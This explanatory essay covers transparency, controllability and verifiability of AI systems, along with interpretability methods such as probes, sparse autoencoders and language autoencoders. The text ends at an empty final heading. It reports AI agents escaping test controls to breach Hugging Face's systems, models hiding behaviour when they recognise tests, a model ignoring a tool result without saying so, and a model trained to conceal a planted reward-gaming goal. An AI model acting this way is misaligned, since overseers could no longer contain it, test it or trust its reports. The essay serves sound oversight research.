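# Transparency, controllability and verifiability as design requirements for AI systems

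## What do transparency, controllability and verifiability ask of an AI system?

Researchers, standards bodies and lawmakers want AI systems to be transparent, controllable and verifiable. A system is transparent to the extent that people can obtain and understand information about how it works and what it is doing. It is controllable to the extent that an authorised person or another system can bring it to a desired behaviour or state, including shutdown. It is verifiable to the extent that someone can check a claim about it without trusting the person who makes the claim.

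Other branches of engineering have similar requirements. An airliner carries a flight recorder, a lathe has an emergency stop, and a second engineer can redo the calculations for a bridge. But people designed these things part by part and know what each part is for, whereas nobody designed the language models behind most of the capable AI systems of 2026 that way.

### How a language model works

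A language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in a text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, the program multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to the sums, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The program picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token.

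A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, stored in a file, and they are the same for every user and every question. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they differ between questions and are lost unless someone saves them. If a unit has the weights 2 and −1 and receives the numbers 3 and 4, its activation is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Anyone with the weight file could redo any single step by hand, but one answer takes too many steps to redo this way in a lifetime.

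Engineers start with random weights and use a training procedure to adjust them, rather than choosing the values themselves. In the first stage, the procedure goes through a very large body of text and compares the model's predicted probabilities at each position with the token that came next. If the model gave that token probability p, the error is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The procedure then uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves all the weights slightly that way. It does this over trillions of tokens. Later stages make the same kind of adjustment towards other targets. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts a task many times, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores the attempts, and the procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring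 ones more likely.

Engineers write the layout of the network, the training procedure and perhaps the grader, but the behaviour is in the weights, not in lines of code that somebody could read, correct or delete. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the engineer Rodvold's 1999 remark that inspecting a neural network's weights "yields little explicit information" about why it produced a result. A grader doesn't determine the behaviour the way an instruction would, because training reinforces whatever scores well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a well-known boat-racing program whose programmers wanted it to race but rewarded it for its score. It collected the same targets over and over and never finished the course.

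Many current models also produce written reasoning, which is text that a model generates while working on a task, before its answer. People can read this text, but it may not match the computation that led to the answer.

On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model inside a loop. A surrounding program picks commands out of the model's output, such as searching the web or running a piece of code, carries them out, and adds the results to the text for the next round. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says that agents browse the internet, write and run code and work with other agents, and that developers now use them to speed up AI research. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended.

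### What each requirement covers

Transparency requires that people can both get information about a system and understand it. Publishing every weight of a model doesn't make it transparent if nobody understands the model. But a company can also withhold documents about a system its own staff understand well, and advances in the science of neural networks won't help outsiders get them. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, gives the example of nH Predict, a system at the American insurer UnitedHealth. A US Senate investigation found that the insurer's rate of refusals for post-acute care, such as skilled nursing and rehabilitation, more than doubled after the system went live. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it had to disclose about the system, until a federal court in Minnesota ordered it in March 2026 to hand over policies, training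 materials and information about how its internal AI review board worked.

Understanding an AI system includes interpretability and monitorability. Interpretability is the study of what a neural network's internal quantities represent and how they produce its outputs. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. That evidence can be actions, outputs, logs or written reasoning, so a system can be fairly easy to monitor even if nobody understands its activations.

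*Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies, provides an agreed vocabulary for controllability. It defines a system state as "one of several stages or phases of system operation", represented by internal parameters and observable characteristics. A controller is an authorised human, or another external agent, that performs a control. A control point is a part of the system's interface where a controller can act, such as a function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals.

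A coding agent's states might be idle, working, waiting for approval and halted. The engineer on duty is a controller, and so is a separate program that watches the agent and can suspend it. The stop command, the approval prompt and the list of permitted tools are control points. ISO/IEC always place the controller outside the AI system. They treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that does the AI work and one that provides the control.

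ISO/IEC also distinguish safety from success. In their example, a credit-scoring system wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and so blocks a loan. The system has failed at its task but has stayed in a safe state throughout. A system can also be in an unsafe state while doing exactly what its designers specified. ISO/IEC treat uncertain states as unsafe, but they concede elsewhere that nobody can fully determine a deep-learning model's outputs in advance, and that unidentified states can therefore always exist. Together, these statements come close to implying that no one can certify a deep-learning system as free of unsafe states.

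A system is controllable in the ISO/IEC sense when it represents its states to the controller well enough for control, and accepts and executes the controller's instructions so that its state changes. When it can no longer receive or carry out instructions, it is in what ISO/IEC call an "out of control state". The specification also covers the handover of control from machine to person and the time and effort this takes.

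Verifying a system requires a specification, a statement of what the system must or must not do that is precise enough to be proved wrong. "The system is safe" is too vague, while "The system never sends a payment above $500 without approval" is nearly precise enough but still needs a definition of approval. Some specifications can be checked much more conclusively than others. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of checks. Formal checks, such as proof-checking software, decide a question completely within a defined formal system. Empirical checks, such as clinical trials and crash statistics, give probable answers. Institutional checks apply to decisions that affect people's rights and opportunities, for example in hiring or credit. The paper classes software test suites as empirical checks. A test suite can cover many cases, but it is never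 complete.

### Two numbers and their sum

Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, has exact versions of the two ISO/IEC conditions. It defines a system's state as the full set of internal numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. This is a finer description than a stage of operation. A system is observable if its state can be worked out from its outputs. It is controllable, in the mathematical sense, if the available inputs can drive it from any state to any other.

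A very small system shows how both can fail. It holds two numbers, which do not change on their own, and displays only their sum. The display reads 4 whether the numbers are 1 and 3 or 2 and 2, so an observer cannot tell which case it is, however long they watch. Now add a control that increases or decreases the first number by any amount. From (1, 3) an operator can get to (7, 3) or (−2, 3) but never to (1, 5). The reachable set, meaning every state that some permitted sequence of inputs can produce from a given start, is here every pair whose second number is 3. Using the control does not help the observer either, because adding 5 to the first number changes the display to 9 in both cases.

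In matrix form, the state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where u is the operator's input, and the display shows y(t) = Cx(t). For this system, A is the identity matrix, B is the column (1, 0) and C is the row (1, 1). A state with two numbers is observable exactly when the rows C and CA are linearly independent, meaning neither is a multiple of the other, and controllable exactly when the columns B and AB are linearly independent. Here C and CA are both (1, 1), and B and AB are both (1, 0), so the state is neither observable nor controllable.

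Small changes to the system repair it. With a second display showing the first number alone, an observer could work out both numbers. Different internal behaviour would also work. If the second number doubles at every step while the first stays fixed, the start (1, 3) gives the sums 4 and 7, while (2, 2) gives 4 and 6, so two readings are enough to tell them apart. Without such a change, no analysis of the display can recover the missing information, because the display does not contain it. Control can be repaired in a similar way. If the system adds the first number to the second at each step, an operator who can change only the first number can set both in two steps.

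An operator of the unrepaired system who cares only about the display can still bring it from 4 to 10 by adding 6, without knowing the two numbers behind it. Much everyday control over AI is like this. Two language models may give identical answers to every question in a test and still differ internally, and an operator who adjusts the answers does not learn which model is running. The difference matters if some later input makes their answers differ. The rank tests themselves do not apply to language models, which are not linear and have vastly more internal numbers, so the example illustrates what can go wrong but gives no method for measuring it.

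### Having one property without the others

People often ask for the three properties in one breath, but a system can have any one of them and lack the other two.

A space probe with a working transmitter and a broken receiver could be transparent without being controllable or verifiable. If it steers by a small decision tree (a chart of yes-or-no questions), and the space agency publishes both the tree and the incoming data, anybody can follow each decision and predict the next. But nobody can change a decision, because the probe can't receive commands. And a sceptic who suspects that the agency has published the wrong tree or altered the data has no way to find out.

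A commercial chatbot may be controllable without being transparent or verifiable. Suppose its operator can reliably halt it at once, remove its tools and restore last month's version, but no one can explain why it gives the answers it does. The company also releases nothing that outsiders could test, and customers cannot confirm which model is answering them.

A system can be verifiable without being transparent or controllable. Imagine a small neural network fixed in the circuitry of a sealed drug pump. The maker has published a mathematical proof that the dose stays under a certain limit for every possible sensor reading, and anyone can read the circuit out of a sample pump and run the proof through a checker. But nobody knows what the network's internal numbers mean, and the pump has no switch and takes no commands.

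These cases are hypothetical, but researchers have also measured the gap between reading a system and changing its behavior. Konrad and colleagues cite work by Basu and colleagues in one clinical setting, where methods that read a model's internal representations detected hazards 53 percentage points more often than the model's output reflected them. An engineer could find the information inside the model, but finding it did not correct the model's answers.

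Still, in practice the properties depend on one another. The first ISO/IEC condition for control concerns information, and a stop switch is of limited use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

### The case for building the properties in

Developers could train the most capable system they can and then add monitors, switches and audits. They could instead treat transparency, controllability and verifiability as constraints from the start, and accept some loss of capability or speed where these conflict with the constraints.

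O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in the Lawfare article *Suspicious Minds*, take the second side on grounds of accountability. They argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, so advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, survey how several disciplines use the word "accountability" and report Schillemans's division of the process into phases. One party gives an account of its conduct, the other questions it and hears the defence, and then comes a judgment, perhaps with a sanction. If a system leaves no intelligible trace of what it did and why, the first phase produces no account for the other party to question or judge.

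Cranefield and Oren add that a party who may later have to give an account must decide beforehand what information to preserve. Nobody can record activations after the computer has discarded them. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that US state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what evidence they must keep. Opacity also makes it easier for the people involved to shift blame. The Carnegie Council's *AI accountability* lists opacity and the large number of parties who build and run a typical AI product among the reasons why responsibility for harm is hard to assign.

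Another argument comes from engineering. If a system's outputs lack some information, later analysis cannot supply it, and someone has to change the system. For language models, the relevant choices come early and are expensive to undo. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes the opportunity to monitor written reasoning as potentially fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it. Architecture is one such decision. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* warns that some architectural changes could greatly reduce what overseers learn from written reasoning, because more of the work would take place in activations. A company that discovers this after a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars is unlikely to start again. On control, ISO/IEC similarly advises designers to identify, during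 design and development, the states a controller must be able to reach, so that testers can check the transitions before anyone depends on them.

Checks added just before release may come too late, because risks now emerge during development itself, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The best-known example is from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI models got around the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model chiefly responsible was for internal research only, so safeguards that begin at public release would never have applied to it. Within a few weeks, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute had also disclosed serious containment failures, according to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI,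 2026).

This incident is strong evidence for having safeguards in place from the first day of development. It is weaker evidence for more legible models, since the main failures were guardrails left off and warnings not acted on or passed on. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails in the company's public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but the tests ran with fewer guardrails. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the company missed or did not act on several signs. By OpenAI's own account, one team noticed unusual activity in late May, but the people in charge of the response in early July did not grasp its significance. Legibility did matter afterwards, when OpenAI's investigators read the models' written reasoning to establish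 what had happened. They would have had much less to read if the models had reasoned only in activations.

### The objection from drugs and surgeons

People wanted intelligible programs long before language models existed. MIRI quotes Margaret Boden, who asked in 1977 for programs that are "intelligible and explicit" so that control would stay in human hands. The common view in 2013, as MIRI summarised it, was that the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent. Nusser had written in 2009 that neural networks predict well but are hard to interpret, while decision trees, linear models and rule systems are easy to interpret but usually predict less well. MIRI had doubts about this view, and wondered whether a system of 100,000 logical rules would be clearer than a statistical network with 100,000 nodes. Written reasoning has since made this trade-off less clear, because it improves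 a model's performance on hard problems and also gives overseers something to read.

If transparency does have drawbacks, requiring it needs a justification. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and regulators today approve drugs based on trial results, even when the mechanism is unsettled. Konrad and colleagues point out that a hospital also needs no theory of a surgeon's cognition before it lets her operate. It relies on her examinations and supervised practice, monitoring of her results, her liability for malpractice, and a procedure for taking away her licence. They call the demand that an understanding of a model's mechanism should decide whether people may use it the "open-box fallacy". They argue that such understanding is unnecessary where someone can check the outputs independently, and not enough where nobody monitors the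 system or answers for it.

Konrad and colleagues would instead authorise particular uses of a model, never the model in general, because performance is so uneven across tasks. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, AI made consultants faster and better at many tasks, but on one complex managerial task those who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer. Konrad and colleagues would require six things for each use: a defined domain, outputs that others can check, monitoring after release, a named party who is accountable, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawal. Each scores 0 or 1 and the lowest score counts, so a use that meets only five of the six is not authorised. Percy and Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, take a similar view and want more emphasis on monitoring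 outcomes.

This is a good argument against a blanket demand for explained internals. It is much weaker against controllability and verifiability, because it depends on them. Outputs that others can check are a form of verifiability, a procedure for withdrawal is a form of control, and monitoring after release requires a system that people can monitor. How much anyone needs to know about a system's internals remains in dispute, and on that question the comparison with drugs and surgeons has some weak points.

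One difference between a drug and a language model is how much a test can show. A pill has the same chemistry in the trial and in the pharmacy, but a language model computes its behaviour from its input, which can reveal that it is being tested. On a benchmark by Needham and colleagues, which Konrad and colleagues cite, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at separating transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The score is the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Humans scored 0.92. If a model's behaviour can depend on that distinction, good test results are weaker evidence than they would be for a drug, and evidence about the model's internal workings becomes more valuable. Konrad and colleagues accept the problem and answer it with more varied evaluators. That helps, but a model may still recognise the more varied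 tests as tests.

A surgeon knows she can lose her licence, her income and, in the worst case, her liberty. The law places duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out. A surgeon also operates on one patient at a time, whereas a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy at once. If oversight relies on learning from bad outcomes, a great many may occur before anyone reacts. For AI, such oversight is often missing. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9.0% of the documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a prospective study of performance after the device reached the market.

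Good average outcomes also do little for a person the system gets wrong. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes the case of Angela Lipps, who was arrested on 14 July 2025 while babysitting at her home in Tennessee. She faced fraud and theft charges from North Dakota because an AI system had linked her to a bank fraud, and she was in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. The United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* makes the general point that democratic accountability depends on decisions that people can explain and contest. Lipps may not have needed an account of the system's activations, though. It might have helped her more to know early on that a machine had produced the link, and to have someone obliged to check it against other evidence. The appeal procedure of Konrad and colleagues would provide for that.

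The strength of this reply depends on how the system is used. The user of a speech-to-text program can see and correct its mistakes, so opacity does little harm. But an agent with administrator rights on a company's servers may have effects that cannot be reversed, a possibility that ISO/IEC tell designers to consider carefully. By the time the outcomes are known, it is too late to stop the agent. Whoever oversees it has to judge it while it is still working, from whatever its designers have made visible.

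## Can a model's internal states be read?

Anyone who runs a language model on their own computers can record its activations. If the model has 30 layers and each passes on a list of 4,000 numbers per token, a 500-token answer yields 60 million activations. A developer can see the model's entire state at every step, but nobody assigned the numbers a meaning, so the developer has to work out what they stand for.

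### Linear probes

A linear probe tests a model's activations for one property, such as whether a conversation is about making weapons. It computes a weighted sum of the activations h = (h₁, …, h_d) at a chosen layer, s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d, and classifies the property as present if s is above a threshold t. For example, with weights of 2 and −1 and a threshold of 3, the probe classifies the property as present for the activations (3, 1), where s = 5, and absent for (1, 2), where s = 0.

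To find the weights, a researcher collects texts with and without the property, labels them, runs the model on them and saves the activations. Logistic regression, a standard fitting method, turns each sum s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(s−t)), where t is the threshold. It picks the weights and threshold that minimise the total of −log p over the texts with the property and −log(1 − p) over the rest. Language models are trained by minimising the same kind of error, but a probe has a few thousand weights instead of billions, so fitting it takes little computing. A cruder method uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as the weights. Either way, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far the model's state lies along it.

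Probes take little enough compute to run on every token a model processes, but choosing a threshold is difficult when the problem they detect is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million conversations, it would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more harmful conversations.

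Such a direction helped to repair a safety test in 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got a rate of 0%, an unexpected drop. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain that the model had become much better at recognising tests, so the tests no longer measured what they were meant to. Anthropic's researchers identified a direction for test awareness and subtracted it from the activations while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. Nanda and colleagues say this only partly solved the problem, so the rate without any test awareness could be higher.

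A probe alone could not have shown that the direction mattered to the model's behaviour. It shows that a property can be worked out from the activations, but not that the model's later layers use it. For example, the last step of a small loan-approval network might receive one activation for the applicant's income and another for their home district, and give the district a weight of zero. A probe would recover the district perfectly, but changing that activation would never change a decision. The probe's success would therefore not prove that the network discriminates by district.

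The labels can also mislead. If all the dishonest answers in the training data are longer than the honest ones, the probe may be measuring length. To find out whether a model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations and compare the effect on the output with that of a random change of the same size. Sometimes the model makes too little use of information that its activations contain, as in the clinical study by Basu and colleagues.

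### Why one neuron can carry many concepts

A probe detects only the property its maker chose. An overseer who doesn't know what to look for would want a list of everything the model represents. The natural place to start is the neuron, a single unit of the network. If each neuron stood for one concept, people or programs could label the neurons one at a time.

Early attempts to interpret individual neurons were discouraging. Researchers found a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In 2023, an Anthropic team rated how interpretable neurons in a small language model were, on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

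The leading explanation was superposition. On this account, a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it gives each concept a direction that runs across many neurons. For example, two activations can represent three concepts if concept A adds (1, 0) to the activations, B adds (−0.5, 0.87) and C adds (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. All three concepts change the first activation, so it does not represent just one of them. But a probe whose weights are A's arrow outputs 1 when only A is present and −0.5 when only B or only C is, so a threshold of zero separates A from the other two.

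The drawback is that concepts interfere with each other. When A and B are both present, the probe for each gives only about 0.5. When all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once. This is usually true of text, since a passage on Korean history seldom also covers tax law and cooking. With thousands of activations, there is room for far more directions that barely interfere.

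Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, now thinks that he and his colleagues misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he describes retraining the old image model with architectural improvements that other engineers had made for unrelated reasons. The size and training data stayed the same, but the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer went from almost none to 99–100%. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. He argues that many apparent mixtures come from a neuron gradually coming to detect related patterns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

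Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one accepts as a single job. He works for Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in positive results. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, in The Information, reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a sympathetic reply on the forum LessWrong, cites a related Goodfire result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. It also points out that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the techniques carry over to models with unpublished architectures. If they do, researchers could study a network directly,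 without the expensive step of untangling it first, though they would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

### Sparse autoencoders

For most of the past few years, researchers assumed that untangling was necessary and used sparse autoencoders for it. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its first half computes the strength of every dictionary entry, or feature, as f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second half rebuilds the activations as ĥ = W_d f + b_d, so each feature contributes its own arrow in proportion to its strength. In the classic version, training minimises

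‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n).

The first term is the squared distance between the true and rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty for using features, scaled by λ. Engineers fix the length of the feature vectors because training could otherwise lower the penalty by making the vectors longer and the feature strengths smaller. Other versions replace the penalty with a cap on the number of active features.

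The three concepts on the circle show why the penalty is needed. When A and B are present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The strengths (1, 1, 0) rebuild these activations, but so do (2, 2, 1), because the three arrows, one unit each, sum to zero. The penalty is 2λ for the first solution and 5λ for the second, so training favours the first, which matches the concepts present. When A, B and C are all present, the activations are zero, so no penalty can help recover the concepts.

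After training, someone inspects the texts on which a feature is strongest and names it. Anthropic's researchers use the named features to examine worrying transcripts and then as probes on other transcripts, but the number of readings is a problem. If 50 features are active on each token, a 300-token reply produces 15,000 readings, many of them about syntax or particular words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of a conversation before decomposing them. They trained an ordinary autoencoder and an averaged one on the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public collection of chats. In one test chat, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features concerned digits and arithmetic. The averaged one's strongest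 feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is what an auditor would want to know.

In a wider comparison, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the judge and preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten from the features alone, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often contain specific phrases. Averaging gives a better overview but loses detail. The team presents the work as preliminary, and a model's preferences are weak evidence of whether a description is correct.

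Whatever lies in h − ĥ stays unexplained, and it can be important. Researchers can measure the effect of losing it by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and checking how much worse the model predicts text. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated that doing this at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people had missed this because papers reported prediction error on a linear scale. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last improvements are the hardest to achieve. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed but found the conversion to computing power difficult, and guessed that the autoencoders could be useful anyway. The estimate is two years old and newer autoencoders may do better, but a list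 of features still shouldn't be taken as a full account of a model's state.

### Tracing circuits

Features describe what a model represents at one point in its computation. Circuit tracing aims to show how the model gets from those features to an answer, by finding the small part of the network responsible for a given behaviour. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this is hard with ordinary sparse autoencoders because a feature is typically a combination of a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so a circuit that runs through them becomes too large to handle. Their transcoder is a wide, sparse network trained to imitate what a layer does to its input. It lets researchers follow the computation from feature to feature without going through the neurons.

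The result is an attribution graph. Its points are the active features, and the lines between them show how much each contributed to the next. Researchers often estimate this contribution by multiplying the strength of the first feature by the rate at which the second changes with the first. If a feature has strength 3, and each extra unit raises the score of the word "rabbit" by 0.5, its contribution to "rabbit" is 1.5. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used this approach on Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of that line, before the model had begun writing the second line.

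An attribution graph can show why a model behaved oddly. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, auditors noticed that the model sometimes disregarded the results of its tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) analyse an example in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A user asked the model to run code to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The attribution graph contained a feature for "ends in 91" that was active while the model was still processing the question. At the final answer, this feature outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool. The model had therefore worked out the answer before it called the tool, and it relied mainly on that answer in its report. The report was still inaccurate, but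 the problem needs a different fix than if the model had made up a number.

An attribution graph covers one answer to one prompt. Its lines are estimates of influence based on small changes, and it omits any computation the features don't capture. To make a general claim about a model, researchers have to repeat the analysis on many prompts and check the results by changing the model's internal states.

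### From activations to sentences

Other tools translate activations into words without a dictionary. The oldest, the logit lens, applies the model's final step to activations from the middle of the model, which gives a probability for each token. Anthropic's Jacobian lens refines this by accounting for how changes at a given layer typically affect what comes later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings, and they report that the new version reveals intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. But a lens outputs single tokens, and much of what an auditor wants to know takes a full sentence to express.

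An activation oracle takes a plain-language question about a model's activations and answers in sentences. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the method in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at those positions the model's activations are added to the oracle's own. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the formula as r + ‖r‖h/‖h‖, where r is the oracle's activation and h is the one being added, so the added vector always has the same length as r. The oracle is trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said or which words came just before the ones that produced the activations.

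This limits what the training can cover, because nobody knows the right answers to the most interesting questions. An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles with further training can have blind spots for particular concepts, so if an answer doesn't mention a concept, that is weak evidence that the activations don't contain it.

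Natural language autoencoders, the subject of the Fraser-Taliente paper, need no questions or known answers. They use two copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations, h, and writes a short text, z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only z and produces AR(z), a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖². If the reconstruction is good, the text must contain much of the information in the activations.

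The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the error from always guessing the mean activation. A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean. Before the main training, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of text snippets and trained both copies on them, which typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

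This objective doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, and in early runs without the summaries, some texts turned into gibberish while the scores rose. To check the final versions, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

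The method helped researchers find the cause of a bug in Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt entirely in English. The translated activations repeatedly described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian, long before the reply began and before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers left in the original language. It is hard to think of a yes-or-no question that the researchers could have tested with a probe to find the same problem.

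The translations also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one translation named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training. General themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and repetition. But they could check only statements about the input, because there is no text to compare with a statement about what the model is "thinking". The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it could add inferences of its own.

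The researchers therefore tested one such reading indirectly. For each of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, they translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any translation described the situation as a test. The baseline was 50 transcripts of real coding work at Anthropic. Two of these counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate of test-aware transcripts was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written output. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate. These results suggest that the readings track something real in the model, but the rates are useful only for comparison because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample.

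The method also requires a lot of computation. Each activation list takes about 500 tokens of text to describe, and the team considers it impractical to translate a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Training the tool for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Some information may also be impossible to express in words. Anthropic researchers reported in July 2026 that Claude can report on a small set of its representations, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing, according to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*. Translation might work well for that small set and miss much of the rest.

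### Looking for a planted goal

Researchers seldom know what a model's activations contain, which makes it hard to grade these tools. Marks and colleagues addressed this in 2025 by training a language model to have a hidden goal that they had chosen, which was to get high scores from its reward model, the program that rates its answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These included biases in favour of recipes with chocolate and against telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and not to admit it.

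Four teams of researchers then examined the model without knowing its goal. Three found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and clever questioning. The fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. Searching the data helped greatly because it contained the invented documents. Bricken and colleagues later gave the task to AI agents, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on those documents and failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may have served largely as a way to search its own training data.

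Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a harder version of the test on a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text only, and gave them in various combinations to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned of its biases as a documented phenomenon. Agents with the natural language autoencoder could do this without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, translated the activations, and found them described as a case of known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder did not help, because it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the biases.

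The result is impressive, but several details of the setup favoured the winning tool. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already been trained on the invented documents. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, because they found that the old rules gave too little. The translations also depended on the choice of layer, and at a later layer they mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. When agents could search just the part of the training data that held the documents, plain text search was enough and the translations added nothing. A planted goal that is described in many documents is probably also easier to put into words than a tendency that nobody has intended or named.

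### A complete explanation or useful tools

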